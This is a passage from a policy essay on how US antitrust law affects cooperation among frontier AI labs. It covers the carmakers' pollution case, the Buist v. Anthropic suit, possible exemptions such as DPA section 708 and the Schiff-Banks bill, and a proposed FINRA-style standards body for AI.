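Competitors can also use joint safety work to delay safety improvements. By the early 1950s, scientists had linked the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. American carmakers began working on the problem together through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share pollution-control patents royalty-free. The arrangement looked generous because any company that found a solution would let the others use it.

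In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four main carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The government alleged that the companies had agreed as early as 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. It also objected to their patent sharing, because a company that had to give its invention to everyone could not use it to win customers and so had less reason to pay for the research.

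The government also alleged specific delays. It said the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models before fitting cars outside California with a fairly simple device that sends leaking gases back into the engine to be burned, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some were willing to. It also said that in 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls were impossible before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices made by outside companies, and the carmakers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

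The carmakers settled the case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, in 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so the government did not have to prove its allegations. They agreed not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls, to license existing patents without royalties, and to stop making joint statements to regulators about emission standards unless the regulator authorised them. In accepting the last condition, the carmakers gave up some of their freedom under petitioning immunity, which protects most joint statements to officials.

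The carmakers' alleged agreement limited safety because no company was to install a device before the others. A minimum review window lets any lab do more. But labs could use the same number as a maximum, by privately agreeing that none of them would offer more than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. They could also agree that none would give evaluators deeper access than its rivals did. Such an agreement would stop labs from competing to be the most thoroughly tested, much as the carmakers allegedly stopped competing to build the cleanest car.

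Farmers whose crops had suffered from smog also sued the carmakers. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit held that they could not claim antitrust damages, because they did not take part in the market where competition had allegedly broken down. By the same reasoning, subscribers who got a new model two months late because of an agreement between AI labs could claim a few dollars each, while people injured because the labs had jointly neglected a safety measure might have no antitrust claim for damages and have to rely on other areas of law.

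### *Buist v. Anthropic*

*Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, case number 3:26-cv-10693 in the Northern District of California, could be an early test of how these principles apply to AI. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They bring a single claim, under Section 1, and argue that an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products restrains both output and quality.

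The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Huamani quotes them. According to Stan, they do not say that the companies are lying about safety.

Besides the executives' public exchange in September, the plaintiffs allege that company representatives had met regularly in a private working group since July, when executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the statement about competitive pressure (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Stan reports that the plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as a sign that the companies knew about the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision not to wait for one as a sign of intent. These inferences are weak, because careful companies ask whether a plan is legal before they carry it out, and some of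 what the labs wanted to discuss may have been legal without a waiver.

#### Have the plaintiffs described an agreement?

Before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, their complaint has to meet the standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. In that case, telephone customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They pointed out that none had seriously tried to enter a neighbour's market, and quoted one chief executive who had publicly suggested that doing so would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, holding that plaintiffs must give enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour is not enough when each company could have had its own reasons for it.

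The *Buist* plaintiffs have more facts to plead. They can point to a proposal for industry-wide limits, public replies endorsing it within a day, and OpenAI's confirmation that it had been working with two rivals. The Ninth Circuit expects antitrust plaintiffs to explain who did what, with whom, where and when, and public statements make the names and dates easy to supply.

The best precedent for their theory may be *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make competing cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films. Each letter named all eight, so every distributor knew the others had received the same request. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the request with each other, but the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer an agreement because the distributors knew the plan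 depended on joint action and went along with it. An essay that every lab reads and that calls on them all to slow down could work in a similar way.

But the distributors changed their contracts after they got the letter. It is much less clear what the AI companies agreed to do. A promise to wait 60 days specifies a period that a judge can examine, while "pacing the frontier" could mean a speed limit, more testing or only a wish for new laws. Altman's clearest commitment was to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI, and giving that access does not restrict output. The working group may have discussed only security incidents and test formats, the safest subjects in the table at the start of this section.

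The July statement could help either side. Its signatories said that competitive pressure kept each company from slowing down alone, so if several labs did slow down, a judge might reasonably suspect that they had agreed to. But the signatories also asked the government to help, which is evidence of a petition. The plaintiffs could call Anthropic's later delay of a training run the first result of the pact, while Anthropic could answer that it acted alone and that a unilateral delay is legal.

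The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the case against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Levine describes alleged private contacts involving those three companies. The main link to SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's public approval of Amodei's essay.

#### How much have subscribers lost?

Most price-fixing victims can point to a price increase, but these plaintiffs say they pay the same price for a product that will improve more slowly than it should. They call this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and competition would have produced a model that scores 120 on some measure of quality. If the pact reduces the score to 110, the price would have to fall to $18.33 to give the same value for money, so the customer overpays by $1.67 a month.

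The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are very uncertain. Before a jury could award damages to subscribers of all four products, the plaintiffs would have to choose a measure of quality and show what each product would have scored without the pact. A slower lab might also have released a more reliable model, which could be worth more to some customers even with a lower score.

Timing makes the damages claim even harder. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared, and they concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product on sale, because development takes months. They argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release. This is less of a problem for their injunction request, because the Clayton Act allows private plaintiffs to seek an order against threatened harm. But the judge would have to define what the companies must stop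 doing. A ban on agreeing on release dates would be fairly clear, but a ban on discussing the pace of AI could also prevent legitimate safety work and lobbying.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement to slow down, they will want the judge to treat it as a plain output restriction. The companies would presumably answer that any limits were part of a wider effort on testing and security. Without a written agreement, the judge may find it hard to decide which description is right until the companies have handed over their documents.

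#### Status of the case

The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had answered in court, and the court had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October, according to Levine. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins was due to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

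Defendants in this position usually ask the judge to dismiss the complaint, so the court would address the dispute over *Twombly* first. If the case continues, the plaintiffs can ask for emails, meeting notes and release plans. Those records should show whether the working group discussed only subjects such as security incidents or also discussed when each company would release its next model.

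## Do the labs need an antitrust exemption?

Whether the labs need an exemption depends on what they want to do together. Sharing warnings about attackers is probably already legal, so the labs mainly need an authority to confirm this. Agreeing to delay their models is harder, because no agency can promise that customers will not sue them. The labs would need a statute that protects them or one that requires every lab to wait. Anthropic and others have asked for an antitrust exemption, a statute that removes specified conduct from antitrust liability.

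### Does legal doubt deter cooperation?

The best evidence concerns distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Chinese labs have used deceptive methods to ask American models large numbers of questions and trained their own models on the answers. Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models' lead had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. His testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by researchers from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the main exemption bill.

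A lab working alone may not be able to detect distillation. Suppose a Chinese developer needs 30 million answers, and three labs, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each investigate any group of linked accounts that asks more than 15 million questions. The developer takes 10 million answers from each lab, so none of them investigates. If the labs compared account details, network addresses and patterns of questions, they would see that one customer was behind all 30 million.

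Meserole said the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he added, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Rivalry is a weaker explanation here than for most failures to cooperate, since every American lab loses when a foreign competitor copies one of them. But comparing accounts would also reveal something about each lab's customers and defences, which a lab might want to keep secret from the others even if the law allowed sharing it.

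The other evidence is weaker. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that company lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests the same fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. But a lab also has an obvious commercial reason not to show a competitor its unreleased models.

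Nearly all of these accounts come from companies that would benefit from an exemption or from people who want Congress to pass one. Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. SpaceXAI's absence from the Frontier Model Forum is hard to blame on antitrust law, because six other developers joined under the same law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working together by September 2026 without an exemption, so legal doubt did not stop them from talking. But the *Buist* plaintiffs sued within days of OpenAI confirming that work, which suggests the lawyers' fears were reasonable.

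Legal doubt can deter a lab even if its lawyers expect to win. Suppose Alder would gain $2 million from joining a testing programme with Birch and Cedar. Its lawyers see a 10% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $10 million to defend, and an overall 2% chance that Alder would lose and pay $90 million in treble damages. The expected cost is $2.8 million ($1 million for the defence and $1.8 million for the damages), which exceeds the gain, so Alder stays out and the public loses the benefit of the tests.

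### What the labs can already use

Four existing procedures could reduce the risk. They differ mainly in whom they bind and whether they could cover a joint delay.

| Tool | Whom it restrains | Could it protect a joint 60-day delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department, in practice | Not against customers or states |
| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC, until it withdraws the opinion | Not against customers or states |
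| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Anyone who sues | No, because it excludes output restrictions |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Anyone who sues | Yes, if the government sponsors the agreement |

#### Business review letters

A company that wants to know whether the Justice Department would challenge a plan can describe the plan in writing and ask for a business review. The department may request more documents, and it can then say that it does not currently intend to sue, that it might sue, or that it will not give a view. It considers only proposed conduct, so the labs could not use the procedure for something they had already started. It normally publishes the request and its answer, although companies can ask it to keep sensitive details confidential.

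The letter states the department's intentions at the time and does not change the law. The department can change its position later, and a judge hearing a customer's lawsuit does not have to agree with the department.

Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for researchers who find an urgent weakness in a rival's model. But the delay partly reflects the agencies' priorities. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health during the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The following month the department cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with federal officials on supplies of protective equipment. The agencies could make the same promise for AI security without waiting for Congress.

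A letter could also cover a whole programme in advance. If the department approved a procedure for exchanging threat warnings, Alder's researchers would not need a new letter each time they found a dangerous prompt. But the labs would have to decide beforehand what kinds of information to exchange, which would be harder for a new type of risk.

#### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC has a similar procedure. Its commissioners can give a formal opinion on a proposed plan if it raises a substantial or novel legal question or is of significant public interest. Its staff can give a less authoritative opinion. The agency generally declines to answer questions that are hypothetical or would need an extensive investigation.

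A formal FTC opinion gives a company somewhat more security than a business review letter. If the FTC withdraws the opinion, it will not take action over what the company did in good faith while relying on the opinion, as long as the company disclosed all relevant facts and promptly stops the conduct. Staff opinions do not bind the commissioners, and neither kind of opinion protects a company from private lawsuits.

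#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, when American companies feared that antitrust suits were holding back joint research, and later extended it to joint production and standards organisations. It tells courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss instead of three times that amount.

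Alder might then join the testing programme. Its 2% chance of paying $90 million in damages becomes a 2% chance of paying $30 million, so its expected damages fall from $1.8 million to $600,000. Adding the expected cost of a defence brings the total to $1.6 million, less than the $2 million Alder would gain. The law also lets the winning side recover its legal fees in some circumstances, which might discourage weak lawsuits.

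Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could meet the law's broad definition of a joint venture, which includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a joint pause or a promise to wait 60 days. He proposes that Congress add an exception for restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

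The law requires a written agreement, so it suits a permanent testing centre much better than urgent, informal contact between researchers, such as a phone call about a security fault.

#### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry towards the needs of national defence. Under section 708, officials can bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement, and the companies get a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for what they do under it. The process works roughly as follows:

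1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
2. A government agency develops the agreement with the companies. It announces the meetings, chairs them and keeps a full transcript. It normally lets interested members of the public attend, though it can close meetings on classified subjects.
3. The attorney general consults the chair of the FTC and finds in writing that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition.
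4. The companies carry out the agreement under government supervision for up to five years, after which officials have to renew it.

A company that relies on this defence has to prove that it followed the agreement and the rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 during the pandemic to let competing companies coordinate the production and distribution of medical supplies. It held a public meeting on the proposal in May 2020, and the agreement took effect in August.

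Section 708 could probably support a common review window for models that are unusually good at hacking, because the government already treats such models as a threat to critical infrastructure and the Act defines national defence broadly. But officials would have to follow the procedure much more carefully than they seem to have in 2026. The August framework is unpublished, and the public accounts of it and of the Joint Commitment mention no finding by the attorney general.

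The government also has to want the agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause, so the administration seems unlikely to sponsor a long joint delay. It might accept a shorter one meant to prevent distillation, because that would serve its aim of staying ahead of China.

### The withdrawn guidelines

The labs lost another source of reassurance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines dated from 2000 and explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects in any industry. Felstead reports that the agencies considered them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

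Restoring the old text would do little for the largest labs. Its main "safety zone" covered collaborations whose participants together had no more than 20% of the market, and it excluded per se illegal agreements. Alder, Birch and Cedar sell most of the country's chatbot subscriptions, so they would fall outside it even if they only ran tests together. The guidelines had a separate safety zone for research when at least three independent competing projects remained outside the collaboration, but a joint project by most of the frontier labs might leave fewer than three.

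On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to issue new guidance, and accepted comments until 24 April. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) proposed that the agencies should ordinarily leave alone AI research ventures, shared infrastructure, safety standards and certain exchanges of technical information. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, argued that excessive legal caution is especially harmful in a new industry, because nobody sees the useful products and standards that companies decide not to develop.

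His proposal would not protect a general agreement to pause or slow down, because it excludes plain agreements on price, output, wages or customers, and restrictions unrelated to a project's legitimate aims. A short wait for test results might qualify if the tests required it.

Just Security reports that several research organisations, including RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks, also asked for guidance on AI security. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had described the government's two aims on 16 April. He wanted American AI to dominate globally, but also to prevent companies from breaking the law through information-sharing and collaboration.

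The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that several antitrust experts wanted the safety zones back. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement by early December. Until they do, the labs have to rely on court decisions and individual requests for advice.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once made the same complaint about sharing information on hackers. The Justice Department and the FTC issued a policy statement in April 2014 because lawyers had advised some companies not to share such information with competitors.

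The statement could not stop private plaintiffs or state officials from suing. Congress addressed that gap 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats or helping each other deal with them. Just Security notes that the Act may have changed the limits of the law very little, but it made them much clearer.

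The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argues that AI needs equivalent protection because developers are usually the first to notice distillation attacks. The table compares the two cybersecurity measures with the bill Schiff introduced.

| | 2014 policy statement | 2015 Act | Proposed AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing security information | Unlikely to raise concerns if properly designed | Exempt | Exempt for six types of AI risk |
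| Joint delays | Not covered | Not covered | Exempt, with notice to the Justice Department |
| Protection from customers' lawsuits | None | Yes, for covered sharing | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose |

The 2015 Act is a good precedent for sharing account details to catch distillers, and Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act's existing wording already covers some safety research. It is a much weaker precedent for joint delays, because a lab that agrees to hold back a model gives its customers less than they would otherwise have had. A bank that warns another bank about a virus still offers its customers the same services.

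Just Security gives no figures on whether companies shared more after 2015. Evidence of an increase would also make the precedent more persuasive, because it would help show that legal doubt, not rivalry, had been holding companies back.

The 2015 Act is temporary, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress revived it. A House draft of June 2026 would have extended it to fiscal year 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), but a long-term renewal had been held up. Labs that built a joint security system around a temporary exemption might have to shut it down whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline.

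### The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July. A House bill of the same name (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with six Republican and three Democratic sponsors, went to the Judiciary Committee the same day.

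The bill covers six kinds of risk from AI:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
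4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
5. AI improves AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of these harms or benefits one of the four countries.

The list covers much more than distillation. Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improving AI could fall under the fifth item if the labs could show a substantial risk of one of the listed harms. The list would not cover an agreement to prevent job losses or political bias.

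To address a covered risk, companies could exchange information or help one another with staff, data, software and other resources. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI.

#### How a joint delay would work

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar fear that their next models could help someone make a biological weapon, and want to give government evaluators 60 days instead of 30. Before starting the delay, they would write to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, naming the specific risk and describing the restriction. The bill requires notice but not approval and sets no waiting period, so the labs could begin holding back their models the day after sending the letter.

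Just Security lists this kind of extended government access as one use for the bill, and a joint limit on early access to powerful models as another. If Alder alone restricted a model to trusted customers, a Chinese lab could instead distil Birch's similar model. The restriction would work better if both labs adopted it, but under current law a court might rule their agreement an illegal restriction of output.

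The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It also does not require an independent evaluator to confirm the danger or a court to weigh the benefit against what customers lose. The labs would make those judgements themselves, at least at first.

#### What the companies would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies have to raise it and prove that it applies. They would need to show it is more likely than not that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. Other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did.

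That could be hard to prove. Suppose a Birch executive writes in an email that the 60-day delay will also give the company time to sell more subscriptions to its old model. A plaintiff would say profit was a substantial purpose of the delay, while Birch would say the executive had only noticed a side effect. A judge might need documents and testimony from all three labs to decide, so the case could last for years even if the labs won.

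The bill might therefore reduce the labs' fear of losing a lawsuit much more than their fear of being sued. If it cut Alder's chance of paying $90 million from 2% to 0.5%, Alder's expected damages would fall from $1.8 million to $450,000. But if the chance of a lawsuit stayed at 10%, its expected defence costs would still be $1 million. Alder would probably join the testing programme, but a smaller lab that gained less from it might not.

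A company that receives information or help would also need internal controls to stop it from using either for other purposes. For example, Birch's security team could use Alder's warning about suspicious accounts but would have to keep the details from Birch's sales staff.

#### The remaining limits

The bill's protection for sharing does not permit price fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The part of the bill on joint delays has no equivalent rule. If the labs agreed to limit a rival's use of their models because the rival had skipped review, they might try to defend the boycott as a joint restriction on AI, but they would still have to prove that they had no substantial commercial motive.

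The attorney general could ask a court to stop a joint action if the companies failed to prove their purpose. Even if they proved it, the court could stop the action if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. That might happen if American labs agreed to a long pause and a less careful foreign developer took the lead. The bill would not let a court stop a delay that met the bill's conditions merely because customers lost more than the public gained.

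The public could not obtain the companies' notice through a freedom of information request, and the Justice Department could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to argue for one. Secrecy is useful when the notice describes an unpatched weakness in a model. It is harder to justify once the labs have fixed the weakness, since customers might never learn why a product came out two months late. A business review letter would usually leave a public record.

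The bill would also provide a defence under state antitrust laws, which agency guidance cannot do. But it would probably not cover anything the defendants in *Buist* had already agreed to, because companies must notify the Justice Department before a joint delay begins.

#### Progress in Congress

According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. The provision does not seem to have survived negotiations, since Gold described it in September as something senators had sought to add. Neither chamber appears to have passed the separate Schiff-Banks bill by early December. If that bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

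### Why a binding law would solve most of the problem

If a statute requires labs to wait, they do not need an agreement with one another, so how much of the antitrust problem disappears depends on what the statute decides. For example, the 22 July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The plan would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of enactment.

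If the official required 60 days of testing, the labs could all wait that long without an antitrust problem. But if each company could choose its own testing period, Alder, Birch and Cedar could not safely meet to write the same 60 days into their plans. The law would require each lab to follow its plan, but the shared testing period would still come from a private agreement.

The July version also defined an acceptable level of risk by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and it applied that standard in assessments of the largest developers. Antitrust courts have been reluctant to make that kind of comparison. Congress can tell a regulator to weigh public safety against other benefits even if a court would not let the companies do it themselves.

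Representatives have since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That makes it less useful as a replacement for an agreement on review times, because labs that want the same strict standard may still have to settle it among themselves. Transformer describes two other proposals that would leave less for the companies to agree on:

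- **The MONITOR Act**, also from Senator Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. A lab that waited for approval would be obeying the law, whatever its rivals did.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits could replace the agreement to slow down that Amodei wants.

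None of the three was law on 4 December. Even if Congress acted quickly, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is four and a half doublings at the pace METR found. Labs that jointly limited their progress in the meantime could still face antitrust suits.

An exemption would still have some uses under a review law. Requiring Alder and Birch to submit their models to the government would not automatically let them compare customer accounts to find someone distilling their models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have backed both the FRONTIER Act and the House exemption bill, so they apparently see a role for each. If a law set the review window, though, Congress could limit the exemption to information sharing and leave out joint delays, the most controversial part.

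### Who supports an exemption?

The Law Reform Institute's researchers argue in Just Security that the Schiff-Banks bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, and that the bill would help small developers, which cannot afford long legal reviews and have no access to the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges. Their confidence seems justified for information-sharing, where the bill follows the 2015 Act closely. It seems less justified for delays, because a company would decide on a delay first and might not have to justify it to a court until much later.

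In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether labs needed special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One respondent warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because it is easier to change than a statute. The Chamber published the answers without names or a vote count, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

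The expert who said guidance is easier to change also objected to relying on existing antitrust principles alone. That approach would invite agencies, and perhaps courts, to weigh harm to competition against a safety benefit, which the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids. Guidance approving a joint delay could face the same objection, but guidance could still settle most doubts about tests and threat warnings. Another expert who opposed an exemption wanted regulation before release instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

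On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the labs' sincerity, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of their request (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion, and noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

A month earlier Ferguson had said that competition among model developers looked healthy and had cited their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A joint slowdown would reduce the activity he gave as evidence of competition. But his vote against withdrawing the collaboration guidelines suggests he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

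The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to build barriers against competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver, so either the companies asked for more in private or the two sides disagree about what counts as narrow.

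Two Republican senators were at least as hostile. Ted Cruz called it "lunacy" for AI executives to warn of disaster while trying to lock in a monopoly, and Josh Hawley said he would never consent to an exemption for three or four of the most powerful companies in history. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reproduces their remarks from Politico. Their opposition may matter somewhat less from January, when Democrats take control of the Senate, but Schiff and Banks need Republican votes to keep the bill bipartisan.

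Hanley and Rao also reject an exemption, but they want safety talks to continue under a structure they propose using "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They therefore treat talks between companies as a temporary substitute for government action, while the Schiff-Banks bill would permanently allow companies to agree on delays.

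## Could an industry standards body set the rules?

While officials and senators argued over an antitrust exemption, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning an organisation that would write common rules for testing models. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public regulator's supervision. The labs modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. FINRA's protection from antitrust law depends on supervision by a federal agency. The labs now reportedly plan to run their organisation without such supervision.

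### From an essay to a planned authority

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, called for a US standards body that would decide which models count as frontier models and test them. At first, labs would share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The labs would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them from the labs, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

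Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the danger became serious enough. This is the part of the proposal most likely to be illegal without a statute authorizing it.

The proposal attracted people who rarely agree about regulation. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and David Sacks preferred it to direct federal regulation. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA.

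The labs' own talks became public in mid-September. They had begun before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, and Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) traces them to the July proposal. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The same day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). His claim is plausible for shared tests but much less so for a shared slowdown.

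Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less keen, although accounts differ on what he told President Trump. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* relays two unnamed sources' accounts of a phone call between them. One source, a White House official, said that Zuckerberg opposed a FINRA-style body. The other said that he did not ask Trump to change course and asked only that anyone appointed to the body share the president's light-touch approach.

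By 24 September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided to set up a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but nobody has explained how it would enforce them.

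The authority does not appear to have launched by early December. In the meantime its founders signed the Joint Commitment, which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path towards self-regulation. The signatories have promised to engage auditors by 31 December, perhaps before the authority that is supposed to certify auditors exists. Each has also promised to adopt its own minimum standards by 31 January. If the authority later replaced those with one common set, the labs' separate decisions would become a joint decision by competitors.

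### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that lives on its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It has more than 3,000 member firms. Its powers come from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and later amendments, and they work roughly as follows:

1. **Joining.** A firm that buys and sells securities for the public has to register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, join FINRA. A firm that dislikes the rules cannot leave and carry on trading. FINRA in turn has to admit any firm that meets its published conditions.
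2. **Making a rule.** FINRA files each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments and then approves or rejects it. The Act forbids rules that burden competition more than its purposes require. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them.
3. **Enforcing it.** FINRA inspects its members and brings disciplinary cases before its own hearing panels, which can fine, suspend or expel a firm.
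4. **Appealing.** A firm that loses can go to FINRA's appeals council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.
5. **Supervising the supervisor.** The SEC can inspect FINRA, rewrite its rules and, in the extreme case, take away its powers.

The second step would be hard to apply to AI. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested rule, which is about two doublings at the pace METR found, and Hassabis wants to update the tests every quarter. An agency overseeing an AI standards body would probably have to approve the method for choosing tests and let the body change individual tests without its approval.

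Courts have also begun to limit what FINRA can do before the SEC reviews a case. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this was probably unconstitutional, because it let a private body decide whether a company could operate before any government review. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would face the same objection.

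This supervision does not guarantee that FINRA is strict. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than pay to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though a consulting firm that advises on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

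### What supervision does for antitrust liability

Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show why the agency matters. The exchange was also a self-regulatory organisation, and its members competed with one another.

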